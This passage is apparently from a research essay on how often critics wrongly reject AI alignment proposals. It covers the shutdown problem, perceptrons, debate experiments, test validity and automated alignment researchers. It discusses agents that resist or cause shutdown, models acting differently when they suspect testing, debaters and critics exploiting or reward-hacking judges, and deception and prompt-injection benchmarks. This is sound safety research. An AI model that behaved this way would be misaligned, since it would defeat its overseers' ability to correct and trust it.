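This rejection has largely stood. *ShutdownMod* (2026) lists several other approaches that researchers have since tried, including objectives with time limits and agents that are uncertain about what people want, but reports that there are still theoretical reasons to expect the shutdown problem to be hard. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method for modifying any goal, which it claims meets four of the five requirements, and gives an extension for the one about new agents. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks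 several goals in strict order, with the ordinary task last, and proves that this gives exact corrigibility in a model with a single decision. Neither result shows that the 2015 proofs were wrong.

The requirements may change. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, on the grounds that an agent whose actions would lead to a catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to stop it. Without that ban, the arm that presses the button on tails would no longer be a clear failure. Removing an arm that presses it on heads could still be one, because the paper keeps a ban on preventing shutdown requests in specified circumstances.

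Utility indifference was unusually easy to assess because it was a precise formula that critics could compare with an explicit list of requirements. They proved that it failed and published the list and the counterexamples, which later researchers used as a starting point. This rejection has held up, but that is weak evidence that objections to vaguer proposals, such as most of the plans that Soares later reviewed, will hold up too.

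### Perceptrons

The best-known false negative in AI research began with a correct proof. A perceptron, a type of neural network from the late 1950s, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such networks couldn't do tasks such as telling whether the number of active inputs is odd.

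With two inputs, this task is called *exclusive or*, and it can be proved impossible for a perceptron with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t. The perceptron should give 1 when exactly one input is active, so w₁ > t and w₂ > t. When neither input is active, the total is 0 and the output should be 0, so t can't be negative. But then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t, and the perceptron wrongly gives 1 when both inputs are active.

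An extra layer removes the difficulty. One unit can detect whether at least one input is active, another can detect whether both are, and a third can output 1 when only the first condition holds. Minsky and Papert thought that extensions of the perceptron would be sterile too, but they had not proved it. Their judgement was understandable, because researchers did not yet have a good way to train networks with several layers.

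*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) recounts how people took the proofs and arguments in Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) to mean that neural networks could make no further progress and that researchers should abandon them. Olazaran attributes this reading to the rise of symbolic AI, which builds programs out of explicit rules and symbols and had its own system for allocating funds. He finds that people who worked on these questions had considerable room to interpret the results differently. Neural networks revived in the late 1980s, almost twenty years after the book, and nearly all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks.

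People can make the same mistake whenever a critic proves that one version of a proposal fails and they drop the whole family. But retellings have simplified the story. The book was not the only cause of the decline, and Olazaran describes how people rewrote the official history after the revival. Papert (1988) complained that the standard version cast him in something like a fairy tale.

These three cases can't give an error rate. People remember perceptrons because the rejected idea later became very successful. Estimating a rate requires a set of judgements chosen without knowing how they would turn out.

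### Scoring research ideas before and after the work

Si and colleagues (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 expert researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea to carry out, written either by another expert or by a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas in advance and then scored the finished projects. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a paper on how research ideas develop, gives the average changes in score.

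| Score | Change for AI-written ideas | Change for expert-written ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the ideas were tested, reviewers gave the AI-written ones 6.00 for effectiveness and the expert-written ones 4.83. Afterwards the scores were 4.13 and 4.78, a difference that was not statistically significant. The reviewers had often guessed how experiments would turn out, and once they had results, they also judged the work more rigorously.

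Three of the four averages for the human ideas hardly changed, but that doesn't show that reviewers judged the ideas well. If half of the ideas had gone up by two points and half had gone down by two, the average would be the same although every early score was wrong. Changes in the averages therefore can't show how often a low-rated idea did well, which we would need to know to calculate a false-negative rate.

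The clearest misjudgement in the study is excessive optimism about AI-written ideas, which leads to false positives. A critic with a reasonable record on human proposals may therefore still be too generous to alignment proposals written by AI systems. The study's outcome measure applies less well to alignment research, because a project can earn good reviews without showing that a method would work on more capable systems. Many alignment proposals are also too large for one researcher to carry out.

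### Picking the better of two ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses a more objective measure. The task is to predict which of two competing research ideas will do better on a given set of benchmarks, so the correct answer comes from experimental results instead of reviewers. Leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing, even when they could look up related papers. Wen and colleagues hypothesised that language models could still learn to outperform human experts, because a model can study far more papers and results than a person can.

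A result like this can be translated into the pass rates of a filter. Suppose the imaginary critic, which passes 70% of workable proposals and 30% of unworkable ones, has to choose between one of each. It will pass only the workable one 49% of the time and only the unworkable one 9% of the time. In the other 42% of cases it will pass both or reject both, and have to guess. Overall, it will choose correctly 70% of the time (49% plus half of 42%).

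A critic who chooses correctly only 50% of the time does no better than a coin toss. The earlier calculation, in which a critic's free opinion added 94.5 units of value, depends on the critic being more accurate than that.

Training can apparently make models better at this kind of task. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on a large set of past comparisons matched or beat leading general-purpose models. The comparisons came from public leaderboards in natural language processing, which may contain errors, according to the paper. The paper also hasn't yet measured how much the trained models would help a group make a shortlist.

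There are two reasons to be cautious about applying these comparisons to alignment. First, leaderboards mostly record methods that somebody thought worth publishing, so the comparisons leave out most of the ideas that people dropped early. Second, a predictor that learns which methods improve benchmark scores on current models may favour alignment methods that look good now but fail later, and there are no benchmark results for systems that haven't been built yet.

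### Following up rejected papers

Medical journals offer a rare chance to see what happened to rejected work, because researchers usually submit rejected papers elsewhere. *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2014) traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004, and counted the citations of those that were eventually published. This study compared the journals' decisions with later citations, whereas the NeurIPS experiment measured whether two committees agreed.

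On the whole, the journals chose sensibly. Papers that editors rejected without review later received fewer citations than papers they sent to reviewers, and papers with lower reviewer scores also received fewer citations. But the journals had rejected all 14 of the most-cited papers, 12 of them without review. In an interview quoted in Legally Sociable's *Many top-cited papers initially rejected by good journals* (2014), Siler called this shocking and noted that one of the 14 had been rejected twice.

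The finding is less damning than it sounds, because these journals reject nearly everything. A journal that accepted 5% of its submissions at random would still have a 49% chance of rejecting all of the top 14. Editors at one or more of the journals rejected 772 of the 1,008 manuscripts (77%) without review, compared with 86% of the top 14. With so few papers, that difference could easily be chance. The editors seem to have been good at recognising weak papers but no better than chance at recognising the most successful ones. This pattern is worrying for a funder if most of a portfolio's value comes from a few outstanding proposals.

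Citations are an imperfect measure, and could make a journal's decisions look better or worse than they were. A paper in a famous journal probably attracts extra citations, which makes the journal's choices look better. But Williams's *The Benefits of Rejection* reports on a large survey which found that papers are cited more often if a journal rejected them and the authors resubmitted them elsewhere. If authors improve their papers after a rejection, some of the top 14 may have deserved to be rejected in their original form.

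Bloom (2014), in *Peer review and gatekeeping*, quotes the study's method, which counts only rejected papers that were later published. This leaves out papers whose authors gave up, which are the cases most like a dropped alignment proposal. A medical paper already contains its results when an editor reads it, and its authors can try another journal the next week. An alignment researcher whose proposal is turned down may have no results to show and no other funder to ask. The journals' error rate is therefore weak evidence about the error rate of alignment critics, and a similar mistake in alignment would probably do more damage.

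### How to study rejected alignment proposals

No study has measured how often alignment critics reject workable proposals. The most important step would be to test a random sample of rejected proposals, not just those that still have supporters.

Critics would first have to record their verdicts, with their reasons and a probability that each proposal is workable. Each proposal would need a fixed description and a stated target, such as models of a certain capability, so that nobody could change the question afterwards. The organisers would then assign the sampled proposals at random, as Si and colleagues did with their ideas, to competent researchers who didn't know the verdicts. They would also have to follow up the accepted proposals to find out how many workable ones the critics had let through.

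The organisers should also decide in advance how to treat repaired versions of rejected proposals. Prover-estimator debate, for example, responds to an objection to an earlier protocol. If it did better than that protocol, it would be unfair to call the objection mistaken. But its success would count against critics who had used the objection to reject every kind of debate. Recording the scope of each rejection would show which case applies.

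The study would have to be large because workable proposals are rare. Suppose the imaginary critic judges 1,000 proposals, 50 of which are workable. It accepts 320, including 35 workable ones, and rejects 680, including 15 workable ones, so the true false-negative rate is 30%. The organisers test all the accepted proposals and a random tenth of the rejected ones, and the test is always right.

| Workable proposals found among the 68 sampled | Estimated number rejected | Estimated false-negative rate |
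|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 10 | 22% |
| 2 | 20 | 36% |
| 3 | 30 | 46% |

There is about a 21% chance that the sample contains no workable proposals, in which case the critic would appear never to reject a workable one. The organisers could get a better estimate for the same money by sampling more heavily from proposals that the critic almost accepted, and giving each of those less weight in the calculation. They would still have to include some that the critic rated hopeless, in case those ratings were wrong.

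An unreliable test would cause a worse problem. The small test in the running example would pass about eight of the 68 sampled rejects on average, and only about one of those would be workable. Someone who took these results at face value would conclude that the critic had wrongly rejected more than a tenth of the sample, when the true figure is about 2%. The organisers would therefore need to run a stricter test on every proposal that passed, and also check some that failed.

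An easier question is whether the critic's rejects are worth testing at all. In the running example, the testing threshold is 4.1%. If 72 randomly chosen rejects all failed a conclusive test, the group could be 95% confident that the share of workable proposals among the rejects was below that threshold. However, even though only 2.2% of this critic's rejects are workable, all 72 would fail in only about one study out of five. In the other studies, at least one proposal would turn out to be workable, and the group could not reach that level of confidence.

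Some proposals could not be part of such a study. Nobody can yet test whether a method works on an AI system far more capable than any that exists, and some theoretical work, such as Altair's, has no experiment to run. For those cases, the organisers could score the objections instead. A critic might predict that nobody will fix a certain flaw within three years without adding a particular assumption, or that a failure the critic describes will occur in a model built to make it possible. The results would show whether the critic understands why proposals fail, though a critic could get these predictions right and still be wrong about which proposals would work.

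## When does an experiment mislead about a proposal?

Experiments can also be wrong about which rejected proposals were workable. The test in the running example fails one in five workable proposals. This can happen when the model is too weak for the method, or when researchers implement the method badly, use too small a sample, or measure the wrong thing. All of these problems have turned up in research on debate, which researchers at New York University reported as unhelpful in 2022 and as helpful in 2023.

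### Debate on hard reading questions

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for right or wrong answers to questions about long stories. Each argument came with quotations from the story. Then 194 online workers tried to pick the right answer out of two. They could look at the whole story, typically about 5,000 words, but had only 90 seconds. Workers did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the quotations, and adding the arguments didn't help.

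In the earlier experiment, the writers had not replied to each other, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of rebuttals. This time 16 judges, picked for their results in a pilot, had five minutes for each decision. When they had little incentive to abstain, they chose the right answer 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% after the first arguments and 72.2% after the rebuttals. The arguments had no statistically significant effect.

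A funder who read these two titles might well have dropped debate. A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the opposite result on questions from the same collection. Its judges could not read the story at all. The debaters, many of them from the university's debating team, had read it and could reveal short quotations that the judge knew to be genuine. The judge could question the debaters and decided when to end the debate. For comparison, other judges took part in *consultancy*, where a single expert argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time.

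*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) kept the story hidden but used language models as the debaters. Human judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, and debate raised this to 88%.

| Experiment | Debaters | Could judges see the story? | Accuracy with debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
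| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | People | Yes, for five minutes | 72.2% | 74.8% with quotations only |
| Michael and colleagues | People | No | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | No | 78% | 80% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | No | 88% | 78% with consultancy |

Michael and colleagues point to three changes that might explain why they found a benefit from debate and the earlier experiments didn't. Their debates had no fixed length, the judge could ask questions, and the debaters knew far more than the judge, who couldn't read the story being debated. Khan and colleagues also found a benefit, but they fixed their debates at three rounds, and judges who could ask questions did no better than judges who only read a transcript. This makes the first two changes look less important, so the most likely explanation is that the debaters had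 read a story the judge hadn't.

If so, debate may have helped partly because it was the judges' only way to get evidence from the story. This would fit the first experiment, in which quotations helped and adding arguments to them didn't help further. But evidence can't be the whole explanation. In the human experiments of Michael and colleagues, judges did worse with consultants than with debaters, even though consultants quoted more of the story per round, because nobody could point out what a dishonest consultant had left out.

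The 2022 results were probably correct for judges who could search the story themselves. They would have caused a false negative only if someone had taken them to show that debate doesn't work in general. Parrish and colleagues had warned that their first study was not strong evidence against the broader usefulness of debate.

### How a workable method fails a test

GPT-4 was probably too weak a debater in 2023 to give debate a fair test. It quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also worse than people at misleading judges, who got the question right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, compared with 60% when a person did. Debate is supposed to protect judges from skilled deception, so it could help little here. A few months later, Khan and colleagues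 had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument, used the most persuasive one, and found a clear benefit from debate.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tried to work out when a model is good enough for debate to help. One model solved a coding or logic problem, a second copy of it criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct, with all three able to see the problem. Debate raised a combined measure of accuracy on right and wrong solutions by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it.

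Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but their two conditions are easy to check before an experiment. If a critic can't outperform the judge, a failed test of debate is very weak evidence about how debate would work with a better critic, and a group should shelve the proposal until it has a better critic.

An experiment can make a workable proposal look like a bad one if the implementation is poor. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to act as both solver and critic on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In early runs the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limiting the critic to 150 words fixed this, although a critic may need more than that to explain a subtle mistake. If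 the team had stopped after the early runs, it would have had good evidence that training with debate fails.

Wells and colleagues found that debate training raised accuracy but that critics increasingly exploited the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems Wells and colleagues used were too easy for their model, so they handicapped it by cutting its reasoning short. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from a team with a competing result, and nobody seems to have tested it directly.

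Small samples cause false negatives even in experiments that are otherwise sound. Michael and colleagues compared 154 debates with 96 consultancies and found a difference of 10 percentage points, which was just statistically significant (p = 0.04). If the true difference is 10 points, an experiment of this size will reach significance only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 260 sessions of each kind. So if debate really worked this well and ten groups repeated the experiment, about five would report no significant benefit, and the results as a whole would look mixed.

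An experiment can also mislead by measuring the wrong thing, which is harder to notice. Most debate experiments take finished models, let them argue and count how often the judge is right. But debate's inventors proposed it as a way to *train* models, and the benefit may appear only during training. When Kenton and colleagues trained a solver without a critic, it learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with it and 77.3% when training on the correct answers, so debate closed 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small, and the team cares more that accuracy held up as training continued, which an experiment with finished models could not have detected.

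An experiment can also make a method look better than it is by comparing it with a weak baseline. In consultancy, the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which makes it less useful than most real assistants, so beating consultancy is easier than it sounds. Elasky and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the solver defend its own answer.

### Results since 2025

Newer studies have tested debate on subjects other than hidden stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debates about COVID-19 raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it slightly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments in front of non-experts. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and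 fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

The first of those gains is less impressive than it looks. The judges in the debate group started below the 50% expected from a coin toss, so answering at random would have improved their score. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, and with so few, their score of 57.6% after the debate isn't clearly better than chance. Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related claim that the debate hadn't covered. These judges scored a similar 58.4%, which the team took as a sign that the benefit carries over. But the uncertainty range for the difference ran from 13 points worse to 15 points better, so the result doesn't rule out losing much of the benefit.

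In tests with AI judges and without any planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop wasn't statistically significant. An experiment with only one of these judges could therefore have suggested either that debate helps or that it hurts.

A debater could exploit people's weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, wrote AI debates about detective stories and then gave one side a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. Across 369 judges, the tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The team kept only versions that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the 8.6 points is the effect of selected tricks. But a model trained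 to win debates would also select its tricks, probably much more thoroughly.

Another question is whether the truth keeps its advantage as debaters improve. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters led judges to the truth more often, because persuasion helped the honest side more. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that true claims had a smaller advantage when the persuader was an AI than when it was a person, and suggests the advantage may shrink as AI systems become more persuasive. That study tested conversations rather than debates, and Khan and colleagues also found that judges became less accurate with more persuasive consultants, who argue without an opponent. The two studies' results are compatible if having an opponent protects the judge.

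*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that it is hard to give people useful help once they have seen the answer of a system they know is usually right. People supervising a good but imperfect model would be in a similar situation.

Debate therefore looks useful for human judges when the debaters know things the judge doesn't. It also looks promising as a training method if developers stop the debaters from exploiting the judge. The experiments available in 2022, taken alone, would have supported dropping debate.

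### Test validity

*Test validity* is how closely success in a test tracks success on the systems that matter. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, modeled test validity to explain why the cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold after inflation between 1950 and 2010, although research tools improved enormously. For example, testing a library of compounds against a protein became about ten times cheaper from the mid-1990s. Scannell and Bosley suggest that companies were screening more candidates with tests that were worse at predicting how drugs would work in patients.

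In their model, every candidate has a test score and a true value, both following a bell curve. The correlation between the two, ρ, measures the test's validity. If ρ is 0, the score is unrelated to the true value, and if ρ is 1, ranking candidates by score puts them in order of true value. A company that tests more candidates can require a higher score and still find enough that pass.

Suppose a group applies this to alignment proposals, 5% of which are workable, and accepts the top-scoring 1%. It could instead test ten times as many proposals and accept the top 0.1%, which would give it the same number of accepted proposals.

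| Correlation | Share workable, top 1% accepted | Share workable, ten times as many tested |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 19% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 27% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 52% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 68% |

At a correlation of 0.3, testing ten times as many proposals raises the workable share from 19% to 25%. Improving the correlation to 0.4 without any extra tests raises the share to 27%.

This is because very high scores are rare. A proposal must score 2.33 standard deviations above average to be in the top 1%, and 3.09 to be in the top 0.1%, so ten times as much testing raises the cutoff by only 0.76 standard deviations. If the correlation between scores and true values is 0.3, the expected true value rises by three-tenths of that, or 0.23. Raising the correlation by 0.1 at the original cutoff produces the same gain (0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23), and it also makes the true values less scattered around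 what the score predicts.

Scannell and Bosley found that a gain of 0.1 in correlation outweighed a tenfold increase in testing over much of the range they studied, and could sometimes offset a 100-fold increase. But more testing helps most when the test is already good. In the table, a group that already has a correlation of 0.5 does better by testing ten times as many proposals (52%) than by improving the correlation to 0.6 (48%).

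Poor tests also reject more good candidates. In one of their examples, a tenth of candidates are good enough, and each test would pass a tenth of the starting candidates. With one test that has a correlation of 0.9, a company screens about 14 candidates for every success. With two tests that have correlations of 0.7, it screens 33, and with three that have correlations of 0.6, it screens 70, because each extra test rejects more of the good candidates.

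The test in the running example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.8, which may be generous for an alignment experiment. If the correlation were 0.5 and 13.5% of all proposals still passed, only 46% of the workable ones would pass, instead of 80%. The information would then be worth about 0.96 instead of 2.65, so a test that costs 2 would no longer be worth running.

Agreement between tests is poor evidence that they are valid. Scannell and Bosley show that adding a second test can lower the share of successes among accepted candidates if it agrees closely with the first test but only weakly with the final outcome. An alignment group could mistake agreement for validity if it tried a method on five small models that share the same training and tendency to give honest answers.

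They also suspect that drug researchers use up their best tests, because once a good test has led to a cure, they move on to diseases with worse tests. Something similar may happen in alignment. If developers fix every failure that an experiment reveals, the remaining failures will increasingly be ones it can't reveal.

### From harmless models to dangerous ones

Drug researchers can check a test by comparing its old scores with what later happened to patients. AI systems that don't exist yet have no outcomes to compare, so alignment researchers have to judge a test's validity by argument. Scannell and Bosley recommend stating a test's *domain of validity*, the range of conditions in which it can be trusted. Classical mechanics, for example, is valid for a jumping flea and the moons of Neptune but not for electrons in an atom.

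Most debate experiments cover a narrow domain. Khan and colleagues note that their debaters were stronger than the judges only in having read the story, and that developers had already trained these models to be fairly honest. It is unclear whether debate would work on a deceptive model. Michael and colleagues add that their debaters might have missed a dishonest strategy that wins. Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested, a problem for the oversight discussed in the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has found some models behave differently when they suspect this.

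On this view, a test on a small, harmless model is weak evidence of how a method would work on a more capable model that might try to defeat it. The method can pass because the small model does nothing to defeat it, or fail because the small model can't yet do what the method requires.

The reply is that many findings do carry over as models improve, and that researchers can look for trends by repeating a test at several levels of ability. The debate results offer some support. Michael and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised accuracy from 78% to 84% in debate and lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancy, though the AI results weren't significantly different from either human result. Khan and colleagues saw the same pattern as they made their models more persuasive, and Elasky and colleagues found a benefit only in the three most capable pairings. A trend like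 this is better evidence than a single success because it suggests that the method benefits from the same abilities that make a model harder to supervise.

Other trends are less encouraging. Elasky and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues, who compared debate with three other kinds of oversight. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between supervisor and model, but all four succeeded less as the model grew stronger. If abilities jump suddenly, as in Soares's "sharp left turn", a trend across current models could stop holding just when people rely on it.

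Researchers can also build some of the danger into the test. Kenton and colleagues prompted their model to behave in a misaligned way before training it. Training still raised its accuracy, and more with debate than without. This slightly widens the range of cases the test covers, although a model following a prompt may be easier to correct than one that has hidden a goal of its own.

How likely a finding is to hold for future models depends on what caused it. Rhetorical tricks swayed human judges because people are susceptible to them, and a more capable debater would use them better, so that problem will probably persist. GPT-4's poor use of quotations should fade as models improve, because it was a weakness of the model, although Khan and colleagues found that honest debaters' poor choice of quotations was still a common cause of wrong verdicts with GPT-4-Turbo. A benefit that depends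 on the model being honest may disappear with a dishonest model.

### Argument or experiment?

A group that distrusts experiments still needs some way to decide which proposals to drop. The alternative is theoretical criticism, which also leads to mistakes. Which method is better depends on the proposal.

Experiments should mislead less often when a proposal's benefits and failures would both show up in current models, and when researchers can check the results against known answers. Training methods for today's models and aids for human judges often meet both conditions. Their success depends on details that are very hard to work out in advance. For example, a proof about ideal debaters would not have revealed that a real critic wins by writing too much, or that a word limit fixes this.

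Argument should be more reliable than experiment when a proposal is precise enough to prove things about. Utility indifference failed because of its formula, so training a model with it would have added little. A model too weak to notice the incentive to press its own shutdown button might have passed the test. Argument is also more reliable for finding failures that appear only when a system is actively looking for weaknesses. Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their debates, where a short quotation could often settle the question. Someone who relied on that experiment alone would have missed the objection that led to prover-estimator debate.

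Criticism and small experiments are both weak filters for a loosely specified proposal meant for systems far more capable than today's. A critic can't prove much about a proposal that vague, and a small experiment tests it outside the conditions it was meant for. Neither gives enough confidence to reject the proposal for good, so the choice is between shelving it and paying someone to make it precise enough to judge.

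## How much cheaper have AI agents made a test?

Researchers' time used to be the main cost of a small alignment experiment. AI agents can now do much of the researchers' work, including proposing ideas, running experiments and interpreting the results. For small experiments that a computer can score, an agent's work in 2026 cost roughly a thirtieth as much as a person's. The saving is smaller when an experiment needs a lot of computing power, and nobody has shown a similar saving when only an expert can judge the result.

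Most of the evidence comes from two studies at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In both, the researchers picked *outcome-gradable* problems, where a program can score any proposed solution.

### Weak-to-strong supervision

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents work on weak-to-strong generalization, the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The strong model had 4 billion parameters and the weak one had half a billion. The models' main task was to tell which of two chatbot replies was better.

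The team measured success by *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − weak teacher's accuracy)

The student is the strong model after training with the weak teacher's help, and the ceiling is the accuracy the same model reaches when it trains on correct labels instead. Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that scores 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23, and one that scores 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

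Two of the study's authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days. They worked for 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or $22 per agent-hour.

The agents probably cost at least as much in total as the people did. If both authors worked eight-hour days at $150 an hour, the rate for human researchers in Anthropic's later study, their time cost $16,800. So the agents got a far better result for about the same money. The comparison is uneven, though, because the agents worked about seven times as many hours and could invent new methods, while the authors were tuning old ones.

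Many directions succeeded even though the authors had expected them to fail, which matters to anyone deciding which proposals to drop. One of the agents' stranger ideas was to train only on the half of the data whose weak labels best fitted the way the strong model internally grouped similar examples. It reached a PGR of 0.75, more than three times the human result.

This is direct evidence that experienced alignment researchers can be too pessimistic, but it doesn't give an error rate, because Wen and colleagues don't report predictions written down in advance or how many of the directions they doubted actually failed. The agents could also submit unlimited solutions for scoring, so the highest scores are probably partly due to luck.

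During development, the team also tried having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began. This worked much worse than letting agents revise their ideas as results came in. The ideas clustered around a few approaches, and many that sounded principled failed. These runs were preliminary, but they suggest that reading descriptions of proposals is an unreliable way to choose between them.

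An agent that can revise an idea may also reject fewer good ones. Wen and colleagues compare their agents with a simpler search program that receives only each method's score. If a bad setting makes training fail, that program might abandon the whole direction, whereas an agent can read the training logs, fix the setting and try again. Kenton and colleagues similarly got debate training to work by limiting the critic to 150 words. Agents also log every failed attempt by default, which would help with Gavin's complaint that nobody knows what the field has abandoned or why.

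The methods only partly carried over to new settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the human result. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, and gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect their set-up was at fault, because they had tried only one simple way of getting the model's opinion of each answer.

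Small models can also make a good idea look bad. In these experiments, directions mostly failed if they relied on a model learning from rewards (reinforcement learning) or from examples in its prompt. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the small models' limited abilities and think both kinds of direction might work on larger models. A group that dropped them because of these tests could be making the same mistake as someone who dropped debate because GPT-4 argued badly.

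### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Public benchmarks already measure these behaviours, which include deception, power seeking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise).

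Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, described a new method in a short paper and submitted its code to a monitoring model. If the monitor approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about half an hour on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result. The agent couldn't change its description after seeing the score, so it couldn't invent a rationale to fit the result.

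On each benchmark, a method was scored by how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result it closed. Raising a result from 60% to 80%, for example, closes half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together before taking a root, so a method that left any benchmark unchanged scored zero overall. A method also scored zero if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

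The agents proposed 1,601 methods. According to Anthropic, the best closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model draws the target into difficult conversations and a judge rates the target's behaviour. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison.

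For a human comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented and scored. For three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's abilities, so a funder who relied on this test would have dropped every idea for those three.

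That would have been a harsh way to judge the researchers because, as Chen and colleagues point out, they couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, so a first attempt had to improve every benchmark at once. The agents' figure, by contrast, is the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the best score would be about 8 points too high on average.

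In the deception results, the size of the agents' advantage depends heavily on the comparison. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' ideas averaged 20%. But the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea. Both methods trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. Much of the agents' advantage may therefore have come from making more than 150 attempts to refine a method that a person had also thought of.

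The check on general abilities was also fairly loose, since it could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. The winning methods made all ten models worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The study was first called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title fits the evidence better because it drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized".

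The low cost of these experiments doesn't make up for poor test validity. The methods carried over to new tests only when the agents had several benchmarks to improve. When Chen and colleagues gave a team a single benchmark for prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2% of the gap on a second benchmark and widened it by 12% on a third. Three other teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark and improved their scores on it, but their winning methods made almost no difference on average on benchmarks the teams hadn't seen.

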